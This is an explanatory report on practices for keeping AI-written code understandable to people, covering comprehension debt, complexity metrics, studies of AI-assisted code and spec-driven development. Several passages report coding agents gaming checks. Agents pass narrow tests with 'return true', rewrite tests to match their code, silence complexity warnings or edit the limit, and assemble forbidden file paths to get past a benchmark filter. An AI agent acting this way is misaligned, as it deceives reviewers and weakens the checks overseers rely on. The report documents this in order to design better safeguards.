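# Engineering practices for keeping AI-produced systems understandable to people

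## What it means for people to understand a system an AI built

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits, runs and tests code across a codebase with little human intervention. The codebase is all the source files of a system, kept with their history in a repository. Earlier AI tools completed a line or answered a question in a chat window, and a programmer still put the program together. An agent takes on a whole task and returns finished changes, often to many files. Even before agents spread, AI was writing a good share of commercial code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cites public statements by Microsoft, Meta and Google that roughly a third of their new code came from AI.

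AI can now add code to a system faster than anyone can read it. Osmani (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. Other writers use "cognitive debt" to mean much the same thing. Engineers have responded with style rules, written specifications, limits on the size of changes, audits and other practices. It is unclear whether these practices preserve understanding or only something easier to measure.

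### From instruction to merged change

The work starts with an instruction from a person, such as "retry failed payments instead of giving up". The agent searches the codebase, drafts a plan and edits the files. It then runs tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. Often the agent writes these tests too. When a test fails, the agent tries to fix the fault itself. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) reported this behavior in the tools of early 2025. Borg and colleagues describe the process as a loop in which the agent plans, executes, validates and revises until it meets a stopping condition.

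The agent produces a diff, the lines added and deleted by the change. The agent or its user submits the diff as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the shared codebase. Automated checks first run the tests again, and usually a linter, a program that checks source code against fixed rules without running it. A reviewer, who may be a person or a second AI, then approves the change or sends it back. Merging adds the approved change to the shared codebase, and deployment puts it on the machines that customers use.

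Someone who writes a change by hand learns a fair amount about the system along the way. When an agent writes it, people are left to learn about the system through writing the instruction and reviewing the result. Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reported that changes came faster and in larger units than reviewers could meaningfully inspect. Some had also stopped diagnosing bugs themselves, and instead handed them back to an agent and relied on the tests to validate the repair.

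### Legible, readable and checkable

Code is readable when a person can follow its text line by line. A system is legible to the degree that a competent person can also readily work out what it does, why it is designed that way, and what effect a change would have. A claim, solution or reason is checkable when someone who could not have produced it can still test whether it is correct.

An invented function shows how these come apart:

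```python
def retry_delay(attempt):
    """Seconds to wait before trying a payment again."""
    return min(2 ** attempt, 47)
```

Understanding a system includes knowing why its code does what it does. Suppose a function in a payment system retries failed requests, doubling the wait after each attempt up to a maximum of 47 seconds. It passes every test and a beginning programmer can follow it, but nothing in it explains why the maximum is 47. The bank's server might close a session after 50 seconds of silence, and somebody left a three-second margin. Or an agent might have tried a few values and kept 47 because it happened to get an unreliable test through. A newcomer who rounds the number up to 60 would break payments in the first case and do no harm in the second. A test that expects 47 records the number without the reason, and an agent told to use 60 will probably update the test as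 well.

So a person can read the function but can't understand the one point that matters. A comment such as "bank closes idle sessions after 50 s" would give a reason that people can check. Someone who would never have diagnosed the dropped sessions can look up the limit in the bank's documentation, or hold an idle connection open and time it. Nobody could check a comment like "tuned for reliability". People can also sometimes check what code does without understanding how it works. For example, anyone can see whether a sorting routine returns a list in order, even if the routine itself is too hard to follow.

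The idea that understanding a program includes knowing *why* it is written as it is predates AI-built systems. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the real product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and documentation are by-products. A person who has the theory can relate each part of the program to the piece of the world it handles, justify why each part is what it is, and respond sensibly to a demand for change.

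Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it using the full program text, the documentation and a lot of written design discussion. In several major cases the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design, and that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw the problems immediately. Some ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the extended compiler without the first group's help, the original structure was still visible but no longer did any good. This is an anecdote, and Naur's conclusion that such knowledge cannot even in principle be put into rules goes well beyond it. It is still evidence against relying on documents alone. When an agent wrote the program, there may also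 be no original programmers to consult.

### Whether anyone has to read the code

StrongDM, a company whose software manages user permissions across connected services, has taken the most extreme position against people reading code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) states the rule of the AI team he co-founded there: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents do the rest of the work.

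The team learned early that ordinary tests were a poor safeguard, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing `return true`. It switched to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase so that the agent cannot rewrite them to match its code. An AI model helps judge what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user. To run scenarios in bulk, the team had agents build working imitations of Slack, Jira, Okta and other services. McCarthy claims that the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the live services.

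The best argument for this side starts from how bad people are at reviewing. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) points to research on automation in critical fields, which found that people who get a machine's recommendation are more likely to accept a wrong one and less likely to notice a problem the machine missed. A tired reviewer on the fortieth diff of the day adds little beyond formal approval, whereas scenarios can run all night against every new version. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly adds the argument that code has become almost free to produce and discard, so people should attend to systems and guardrails. On that view, an owner who needs a component to behave differently can have it written afresh from the specification without ever understanding the old one. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*,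 reports that StrongDM released its own coding agent as three specification documents with no code.

Many developers hold a milder version of this view. *Read the code* (2026) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who watches the stream of output, looks at key parts and admits that "most code I don't read". The post's author reads everything and says it takes hardly any time. Both may be right about their own work. Osmani notes that leaving code unread is mostly a habit of people working alone, and that the situation is very different in a team where others have to maintain the code.

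The other side's best argument is that nobody can write a test for behaviour they have not thought of. Osmani gives the example of an item that should stay visible while the user drags it across the screen. No one writes a test for this because no one imagines that the item might turn transparent. Keeping scenarios out of the agent's reach stops it from cheating on them but does little to catch cases nobody imagined, although a model judging whole runs might catch some. An agent may also change how a program behaves and update hundreds of tests to match, so that they all pass, but somebody still has to know which tests should have changed.

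People also need to understand a system after its code is merged, when they have to change it, deal with failures in production and answer for what it does. Osmani retells software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team that, by week seven, could not make simple changes without breaking something. No one on the team could explain the design decisions. An O'Reilly article cites two Amazon outages in March 2026, of about six hours each, which public reporting linked to AI-assisted code shipped without governance checkpoints. This evidence is second-hand, and the article's statistics on rising incidents come from companies that sell products in this area. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) observes that nobody at StrongDM looked at the work, although legal frameworks assume that someone did.

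McCarthy reports how many scenarios the team can run but not how many defects get past them, so an outsider cannot judge how well the method works. The problem of unforeseen behaviour looks hard to escape, since adding scenarios only reduces it. How much this matters depends on how much harm a surprise would do. O'Reilly proposes sorting changes on that basis. Engineers would read every line that handles authentication, money, permissions or the destruction of data, but would inspect only the design of a noncritical utility. By that rule, they would read all the code in StrongDM's own product, because it manages permissions. Willison, who admires the project, also remarks that security software is the last thing one would expect a team to build this way.

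### Evidence of understanding, and stand-ins for it

The direct way to test whether people understand a system is to give them tasks that require understanding it, such as finding planted faults, predicting how it will behave, or, for newcomers, changing it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people could find errors planted in code. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short Java method by hand and another with the help of an AI chat tool, and saw only the task description for a third. The researchers then added small errors to all three, such as a reversed condition or a count that was off by one. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. These differences did not show up in the researchers' tests,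 which all the original solutions had passed. One participant described being done once the tests passed and leaving "a problem for my future self."

The gap was modest, though. The AI saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added about half a minute to the later search. Memory explains part of the gap, since participants said they remembered the original line for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. The tool was also a small chat model working on single methods, which is very different from an agent working freely across a large codebase.

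In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets. The agent ran on an older model, GPT-4.1. The agent group built better games but scored far lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend their game without the agent, the agent group's lead mostly disappeared, and it reversed once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first version.

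The agent group scored lower than the other group on three of the four types of question, including what a snippet was *for*. It did about as well on the fourth type, prediction, which asked what would happen if a given snippet changed. One possible reading is that people can work out the local effect of an edit from the lines on the screen, as with the 47 above, but have to learn the purpose from somewhere else.

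In the newcomer test, by contrast, Borg and colleagues had developers take over code that strangers had written with or without AI, and found no significant difference in how fast or how well they could extend it. The experiment dates from late 2024 and largely predates agents. Its findings are compatible with those of the other experiments, because it tested how legible the code is to a stranger, while the others tested what the code's own producers knew. A team could therefore have AI-assisted code that is as legible as any other but that nobody on the team understands yet.

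Experiments like these are too slow for companies to run on every pull request, so organisations use proxies that are easy to count and that they hope correlate with understanding. The classic proxies are complexity scores. The best known, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code, and `retry_delay` gets a 1, the best possible score. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes earlier work in which none of the metrics tested, including cyclomatic complexity, accurately represented how understandable code was. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) found a moderate correlation, but with how understandable the code *seemed* to the participants.

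Counting comments may be a worse way to judge how well people understand code. Among the agent users in the game study, those whose code had a smaller share of comment lines understood it better, though with 27 people this is only weak evidence.

A completed review is also weak evidence that people understand a system. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), reviews reveal lost understanding only if reviewers examine the reasoning and assumptions behind a change as well as its behaviour. Balepur and colleagues found that students who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who let everything through, but still less than the chatbot group's average. Documents are weak evidence too, since the second group in Naur's compiler story had plenty of them and still didn't understand the compiler's design.

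### Where the cost falls

The legibility tax is the speed or performance that people give up to make a system or its output easier to understand or check. The agent may need more computation, more attempts or more time. An O'Reilly article estimates that adding a second agent as reviewer roughly doubles the computing bill. People may also need to spend more time on review. The same article estimates 15 to 30 minutes per pull request for a human reviewer, and about an hour for a fuller set of comprehension exercises on a critical change, but warns that these figures are practitioners' illustrations and aren't based on a controlled study. The finished system may also perform worse. A plain design can run slower than a tangled one, and a model can lose some accuracy when it writes solutions that people can check, a loss that researchers have measured.

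Doing without human readers can be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and says the approach interests him far less at that price.

Rules on style and complexity are the most familiar practices for keeping AI-produced systems understandable. Researchers have also studied specification-first work across 266 repositories. OpenAI enforces strict module boundaries in a million-line codebase where human review is optional, Bloomberg limits the size of a change, and the compiler project LLVM has rules on human authorship. Some researchers want agents to give checkable reasons for their changes, and others train models to write solutions that are easy to check. Aviation has long had a standard for certifying generated code, DO-178C. The newest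 idea is to audit what people still understand when AI systems do AI research.

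## Readability and complexity rules, and a trial of AI-assisted code

Programmers limited the length and complexity of functions long before AI wrote code, and many teams now hold agents to the same rules. Other rules cover naming, layout, and which modules may depend on which others. Safety-critical C software often has to follow MISRA, a stricter set of rules. A team can impose such rules before the agent writes code, while it writes, or when it submits the result.

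The simplest way to apply readability rules is to write them down for the agent. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reads a file named `.cursorrules` in the team's repository. The team might use this file to ask for short functions, descriptive names and shallow nesting, but nothing checks whether the agent complied.

A linter can check complexity limits and return the results while the agent is still working. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) built such a loop in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. Whenever the agent changes code, a tool measures the changed functions and adds a short report to the text the model reads before its next step. One report listed a function named `attrib` with a complexity of 18 against a limit of 6. The agent could then rework the function before moving on.

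A gate runs the same sort of check on the pull request and blocks the merge if the code fails. An agent can't ignore a gate, but it may be able to bypass it. In Python, the comment `# noqa: C901` switches off the usual complexity warning for a function, and the complexity limit is often set in a file that the agent can edit. A reviewer who sees only that the check passed won't know that the agent changed the rule instead of the code. Chapados and colleagues saw similar behaviour in one of their benchmarks. Agents got past a simple filter by assembling forbidden file paths from pieces, and the researchers discarded 36 runs in which agents had reached hidden material or finished library code.

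### What the scores count

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of decision points in a function plus one. A decision point is any place where the code can go one of two ways, such as an `if`, a loop, or an `and` or `or` inside a condition.

Suppose a function works out whether a customer gets a refund. It makes six decisions about the payment and six about the customer, so it scores 13 and fails a limit of 10. An agent can fix this by moving half of the decisions into a second function:

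```python
# Before: 12 decisions, score 13, fails
def refund(payment, customer): ...

# After: 6 decisions each, score 7 each, both pass
def refund(payment, customer): ...
def refund_for_customer(payment, customer, fee): ...
```

Anyone who needs to know why a customer didn't get a refund still has to follow 12 decisions, and now also has to track the fee as it passes from one function to the other. The two scores add up to 14, one more than before, because each function's score starts at 1.

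The split may still be worth making. If the checks on the customer make sense on their own, someone fixing them can ignore the payment half, and other readers can see from a good name what to skip. The scores would be the same if the agent just cut the function in the middle and named the second part `refund_step_2`, but the reader would gain nothing.

Cyclomatic complexity also doesn't account for how decisions are arranged. Three `if` statements score 4 whether they are in a row or nested inside one another, although most people find the nested version harder to follow. SonarSource, the company behind the code checker SonarQube, developed cognitive complexity to account for this difference. It adds an extra point for each level of nesting, so the three in a row score 3 and the nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Splitting a function lowers this score too. If the agent moves the inner two decisions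 into their own function, the nesting count restarts from zero and the total falls to 4, although the program still has the same three decisions.

CodeHealth is a broader score from CodeScene, a Swedish company that sells code analysis. As Borg and colleagues describe it, a file with no problems gets 10, and each "code smell" the software finds lowers the score towards 1. The software looks for more than 25 smells, including deep nesting, duplicated code and methods with too many branches. A project's score is the average of its files' scores, weighted by file size.

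### Handing the code to a stranger

*Echoes of AI*, the experiment in which developers took over strangers' code, used CodeHealth alongside measures that involve people. The researchers registered their plan in advance. In all, 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers, completed a task on a Java web application for finding recipes.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to the application, producing 76 working solutions, 39 with AI assistants and 37 without. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter in the AI group. Borg and colleagues don't treat this as a causal result, because they gave AI to people who already liked working with it and the other group contained more advanced Java programmers.

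The second phase was a randomised trial. Another 75 developers each received one of the first-phase solutions and extended it without AI, and a random draw decided whether they got code from the AI group or the other group. The results were close on every measure:

| Second-phase result | Started from AI-assisted code | Started from unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
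| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines run by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Completion times varied so much that, despite the 37-minute gap, the data are consistent with anything from a 90-minute saving to a 38-minute loss. A separate Bayesian analysis did find a small CodeHealth advantage, about a tenth of a point, when the first developer was a habitual AI user.

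The trial was too small to rule out a real difference. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase and got 75. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The timings are also rough. Nearly half of all participants took breaks or spread the work over several sittings, and for most of these people the researchers relied on the participants' own estimates of their time.

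The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common. Most of the AI group used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and nobody handed the whole problem to an autonomous agent, so these developers steered the work closely. Code that an agent writes largely alone could be easier or harder to take over.

The lead author works for CodeScene, whose software produced the CodeHealth scores and the counts of code smells. Much of the evidence linking CodeHealth to maintenance costs and defects also comes from the company's researchers. The study used stricter CodeHealth thresholds than usual so that the score would pick up differences in a small program. But completion time and test coverage, which were measured with other tools, also showed no significant difference. The conflict of interest therefore casts more doubt on CodeHealth as a measure than on the main result.

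The code also differed in ways the averages don't show. Among developers who started from AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% of the others. The researchers traced this mostly to the search function, where people added a new filter as one more branch. Developers who started from unassisted code more often added another smell, passing around long lists of simple values. These changes moved the score in the same direction in both groups, so the averages were almost equal.

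One participant in the first phase used the AI as extensively as possible and added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 lines. Roughly 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a styling library. The project got the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase, 8.88. Borg and colleagues judged the added code good but noted that a bigger codebase takes more effort to maintain. The CodeHealth score is an average over files, so it doesn't reflect that the next developer has several times as much to read.

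### Scores in working projects

A task that takes an afternoon is too short to show what happens as AI-written code builds up over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared how these projects changed with how 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt Cursor changed over the same months, which removes the effect of trends common to both groups.

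In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this increase disappeared after two months. SonarQube's warnings and total cognitive complexity also rose, and stayed higher. Warnings rose by about 30%, and complexity rose by 41.6% according to the paper's main results but 25.1% according to its discussion.

Much of this rise came from the projects growing, since the total increases whenever someone adds a function with a decision in it. When He and colleagues adjusted for size and other trends, the effect on warnings disappeared, and adopters' code was about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects. The 9% figure better indicates whether the code itself had become more tangled, but the larger figure still matters to the people who maintain all of it.

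The researchers also estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the number of lines it adds later by 64.5%. But complexity probably doesn't explain why the early burst of speed ended so soon, because in their model it would have had to roughly triple to cancel the benefit of Cursor. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

He and colleagues used configuration files, such as `.cursorrules`, to identify projects that had adopted Cursor. These files can hold written instructions to the agent, yet complexity rose in the projects that had them. This is only a hint that written rules are weak on their own, because the files may not have included rules about complexity. A configuration file also shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and projects in either group may have used other AI tools. However, warnings and complexity increased more in projects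 where the people who had edited the Cursor files wrote most of the changes, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause.

Atlassian (2025) got a more reassuring result for its own coding agent, RovoDev, which ran on GPT-4. The company compared the agent's code with human code for 144 real work items, covering 250 files in six languages, and found no significant difference in complexity or comment quality. The agent's TypeScript and Python were slightly longer and scored slightly worse for maintainability. Both studies could be right, since the code for each work item can look normal while a project that accepts hundreds of such changes gets harder to follow.

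Atlassian measured readability with formulas that count lines, comments, decisions and distinct symbols. It also surveyed 118 practitioners, of whom 39% thought AI-generated code was more readable than human code and 34% thought it was about the same. Neither method tested whether anyone understood the code, so Atlassian's conclusion that teams can trust and maintain it goes further than the data.

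### When the agent works towards the score

Chapados and colleagues tested what happens when agents see the complexity scores of their code as they work. They gave four models long Python programming tasks from three benchmarks. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, are proprietary, while GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have open weights. Some agents received complexity reports with a limit of 6. Others received the same general advice on writing maintainable code but no measurements, and a third group received no messages. Further groups received reports on test coverage (which lines the agent's own tests had run) or both kinds of report.

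The main measure, called erosion, is the share of a program's complexity in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function's weight is its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines. If the refund function above were 100 lines long, its weight would be 13 × √100 = 130. If the program's other functions were all simple and had a combined weight of 130, erosion would be 50%. After the split, no function scores above 10, so erosion drops to zero, although all 12 decisions remain.

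The complexity reports had a large effect on this measure, especially on SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which an agent keeps extending its own program as new requirements arrive. With general advice alone, about 70% of the complexity in GPT-6 Luna's programs was in functions with a complexity above 10. With the reports, less than 1% was. The effect was much smaller when agents updated existing projects, where most of the code was already written.

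To check how much of the improvement came from splitting functions, the researchers recalculated the scores as if every function called from only one place had stayed inside its caller. About nine-tenths of Luna's improvement on SlopCodeBench disappeared. Luna had simplified its programs somewhat, reducing the total number of decisions by 14%, but most of the gain came from moving decisions into separate functions. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries from a specification, the reports cut erosion for DeepSeek and GLM by about half while the number of decisions hardly changed. Every agent with complexity reports had also received the general advice, which warned against pointless helper functions.

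Some of the splitting was probably useful. The recalculation undoes good splits as well as bad ones, including some made by the libraries' original authors. The researchers examined the 20 largest improvements from the DeepSeek and GLM runs and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that could be tested separately. But they looked only at the largest improvements, and no independent readers tried to work with the resulting code.

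People do this too. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues found that 38% of first-phase developers working without AI didn't fix a badly structured block in the search function. These developers had typically just moved it into a new method. CodeHealth still flagged the block there because it checks for that pattern. Under a plain limit on complexity per function, the change could have counted as an improvement.

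Improving one score can also make another worse. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents only the coverage reports, erosion on SlopCodeBench rose for three of the four models. Giving agents both coverage and complexity reports avoided this, but they fixed fewer of the complex functions than with complexity reports alone.

The experiment also gives some idea of how much written advice can do without measurement. On SlopCodeBench, general advice cut erosion by 38 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, leaving only about 5% for the complexity reports to remove. For the other three models, it cut erosion by 13 to 20 points and left more than 40%. A team therefore can't assume that instructions that work with one model will work with another.

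The overhead for legibility was low. In the runs where the researchers measured it, the added messages made up about 1% or less of the text the models processed. Coverage reports could add far more overhead because the tool had to rerun the agent's tests after every change. On SlopCodeBench, these reruns added 33% to 44% to the time the model itself took.

Complexity reports had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the finished programs passed, though giving agents both kinds of report could still cause a small loss. On SlopCodeBench, the pass rate fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points with both, which could be due to chance. When the researchers counted missing results as failures, the drop was 4 points and statistically significant.

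Warning counts are even easier to improve without making the code much simpler. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) had agents clean up three open-source projects. The agents removed between 72% and 88% of the SonarQube warnings, but cognitive complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5% to 9%. Much of the work was deleting dead code, removing repeated text and replacing outdated constructions. The agents also broke up some very large functions, which, as the researchers note, spreads complexity across more functions without removing it. A manager who relied on the warning count would have overestimated how much easier the logic had become to follow.

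Clean code may still save agents work. Trivedi and Schmitt gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 33 tasks on clean and messy versions of six projects, including these three, and ran each task ten times on each version. The agent succeeded equally often on both. On the clean versions it used 7% to 8% less text and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool used to define "clean" here, and their reported results come from one agent running one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the result holds up, teams would have a reason to enforce these rules even if the rules didn't help human readers.

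### Whether a better score means better understanding

An older line of research, on code that people wrote, found no metric that accurately represented how understandable the code was. For code written by agents, the closest thing to a direct test is a small analysis within the student game experiment. Among the 27 students who used an agent, Balepur and colleagues found that those with shorter programs correctly answered more questions about their own code. So did those whose programs scored lower on "volume", a measure based on a program's length and its number of distinct symbols.

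Shorter code may not have caused the better understanding, because students who understood the task better may have asked the agent for less. The measures also overlap, so the analysis can't show which of them matters, and it didn't include cyclomatic complexity. Balepur and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They suggest training agents to write more readable code, but warn that agents might learn to exploit the metrics.

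Such training could go wrong with comments. Atlassian uses comment share as one measure of readability, but a higher share was associated with lower understanding among these students. An agent could easily raise the share by describing every line in English. In *Echoes of AI*, 79% of the AI-assisted solutions added comments, compared with 54% of the others. Borg and colleagues remark that surface-level comments, which AI tends to produce, have limited value to human readers and can become false as the code changes.

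A complexity limit is still worth having as a warning. A function with 40 decisions deserves a second look, whoever wrote it, and the check takes almost no effort. But the evidence doesn't support treating a pass as a sign that people can follow the code, especially when the agent knew the limit and worked towards it. To catch functions that were split only to meet the limit, a team could also track the total number of decisions or have a reviewer ask what each new function is for.

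These scores don't measure whether anyone knows the reason for a design. The payment function with the unexplained maximum of 47 seconds would pass every limit in this section. Still, several of the students said that good names, comments and a modular structure made their code easier to extend. One added that the comments showed where new features should go, but that "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

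## Writing the specification first, as studied in 266 repositories

A specification is a document that states what software must do and how to tell whether it does it. It can also record reasons that rules on style and complexity don't lead anyone to write down, such as why a payment system waits at most 47 seconds. In specification-first work, which tool makers call spec-driven development, a person and an agent agree on this document before the agent writes any code.

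The idea of writing the specification first is about five decades old. It was hard to sustain because specifications took a lot of work to write, went out of date, and were hard to match to the code. Agents have removed much of the writing work, since they can draft a specification in minutes and work from ordinary English. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them added since the start of 2025.

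The usual alternative is to tell the agent what to do in a chat. Once the chat is over, teammates have only the code. To check whether the system meets its requirements, they have to infer those requirements from what the code does, as *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out.

### From request to code

Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, has the simplest workflow of the three best-known tools. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) describes a workflow built around three documents. The agent first turns the user's request into requirements, each with acceptance criteria (the conditions the result must meet). It then writes a design covering components, data and error handling. Finally, it writes a list of tasks, each with the numbers of the requirements it serves. The user approves each document before the agent starts the next, and can inspect the code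 task by task.

GitHub's Spec Kit works with many agents. A team starts by writing a "constitution", a set of principles that apply to every change. For each change, the user types one command to get a specification, another for a technical plan and a third for the tasks. The documents contain checklists that the agent should complete before moving on. Böckeler warns that nothing guarantees the agent will follow these checklists, since an AI model interprets them.

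OpenSpec, from the company Fission AI, keeps one lasting specification for each part of the system. When someone wants a change, the agent writes a separate document with the requirements to add or alter. After the agent finishes the code, the tool merges these requirements into the lasting specification and archives the change's files.

| | Kiro | Spec Kit | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of a new specification | One feature | One change | One change |
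| Place for technical design | Design file | Plan file | Design file |
| Human approval | Between phases | User starts each step | None required |
| After the code is finished | Team updates the specification as the feature changes | Team decides | Tool merges the change and archives its record |

Few people follow these workflows as published. Of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, only two used a tool with its default settings. Seven approved each phase, sometimes after only skimming the document. Ten approved the specification and then let agents do the rest with little supervision.

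### A specification for one feature

Here is an invented specification for the payment system's retries:

```text
Retry failed payments

Purpose
  Customers lose their order when the bank is briefly unreachable.

Behaviour
  1. If the bank does not answer, try again, up to 10 attempts in all.
  2. If the bank declines the card, do not try again.
  3. Never charge an order twice.

Limits
  Wait at most 47 seconds between attempts. The bank closes idle
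  sessions after 50.

Out of scope
  Telling the customer about a retry.
```

An agent might write this loop to implement it:

```python
for attempt in range(10):
    reply = bank.charge(order)
    if reply != "no answer":
        return reply
    sleep(retry_delay(attempt))
```

The loop is short and readable, and it follows the first two rules. But when the bank doesn't reply, either the request never arrived or the bank took the money and its reply got lost. In the second case, the loop charges the customer again. A reviewer who knows payment systems might notice this from the code alone. With the third rule, any reviewer has a reason to check what prevents a second charge, and will find that nothing in the loop does.

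The document also tells the reviewer that the team chose not to notify customers, and it gives the reason for the 47 seconds. Without the document, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the missing message was deliberate or an oversight.

Reading the specification can also expose gaps before any code exists. This one doesn't say what happens to the order after the tenth failure, so the agent will have to choose. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who said the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

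### How long the specification stays in use

Böckeler distinguishes three levels of the practice. In "spec-first", the team writes a specification for the task at hand and has no further plans for it. In "spec-anchored", the team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the feature changes. In "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification, and agents generate the code from it.

Suppose the bank later decides to keep idle sessions open for 90 seconds. A spec-first team would change the 47 in the code to 90 and perhaps write a new specification for that change. A spec-anchored team would also update the old specification. At the third level, someone would edit one line of the specification and have an agent regenerate the code.

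When Böckeler tried the tools in September 2025, she judged both Kiro and Spec Kit to be spec-first. Kiro's documentation now tells teams to keep one specification per feature up to date, according to Agarwal and colleagues, and Spec Kit's documentation has left the choice to the team since June 2026. (A comparison in *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) has Kiro deleting its specifications once a feature ships, which doesn't fit that documentation.)

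Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, argues for the third level with a small experiment. He had a language model specify a coding agent in 926 words, which an engineer can read in under five minutes. Claude Code implemented the specification as a single Python file. He then gave the new agent its own specification, and it produced another working version of itself. Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand. He concludes that teams should review the specification instead of the code, which they can regenerate.

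That trade is attractive, but the example is easy. Coding agents are a familiar kind of program, so a model can probably fill many gaps in the specification with conventional choices, but it couldn't infer a particular bank's session limit. Monperrus leaves open whether the method scales, since a longer document may contain contradictions that only show up in complicated situations. StrongDM's specification for its own agent has about 34,900 words, roughly 38 times as many as the specification in this example.

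Code regenerated from the same specification also varies between runs. Böckeler found this when she tried a framework from the company Tessl that marks generated files with a warning not to edit them. She had to make the specification more and more specific to reduce the variation. A person who understood one version of the code might have to start again with the next. The experience reminded her of model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from formal models, which never caught on because it brought too much overhead and too many constraints.

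Even short specifications can contain mistakes. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) describes whenwords, a small software library published as a couple of documents and a set of tests, with no code. A reader noticed that the text specified rounding up in several situations where three of the tests rounded down. He found a real fault without seeing any implementation, which is a point in favour of the practice, though it does require somebody to read the specification.

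### What the repositories contain

Most claims about specification-first work have come from the companies and developers who make the tools. Agarwal and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Google, studied how people use it in practice. They analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which were relevant, and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools. They also collected 470,795 specification files from GitHub, and searched separately for Kiro's files, which have different names.

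Many of those files came from homework, copied templates and brief experiments. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that used a recognisable tool and had an open-source licence, at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) to their specifications. This left 266 repositories with 36,890 specifications. OpenSpec produced 78% of these files, so the results mainly describe its users.

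An AI model read a sample of 1,000 specifications and had to support each judgement with a quotation. By its count, nearly all contained requirements, but 77.6% also contained implementation detail, meaning how to build the software. OpenSpec and Spec Kit both instruct users to keep such detail out of the specification. Interviewees said they added it when they didn't trust the agent with a difficult task, or when the agent had no way of getting information about an internal system.

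The extra detail can make a specification go out of date when the code changes, a drawback that none of the interviewees mentioned. Three-quarters of the specifications with implementation detail named things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions. If the retry specification required the agent to use a function called `retry_delay`, the specification would become wrong as soon as someone renamed the function, even though customers would notice no difference.

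There are also signs that people leave a tool's template largely unchanged. Half of the specifications in Spec Kit's main folder still contained "(mandatory)", a note from the tool's blank template. Claudino and colleagues note that a specification can have something under every heading and still leave assumptions unstated or contradict its own plan.

Of the specification files, 98.3% had a single author, partly because most had only one commit and a single commit normally has one author. But the published percentages imply that about nine in ten files with more than one commit also had a single author. In 63% of the repositories, only one person had ever written or edited a specification.

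Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 inline comments on specifications, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments. People started only 112 of the discussions. Some people may have discussed the specifications in meetings or chats, which GitHub doesn't record. Interviewees who read every specification in full mostly worked in organisations where several people reviewed it together. But most of the interviewees who hadn't built a tool read specifications only in part or left the review mainly to agents.

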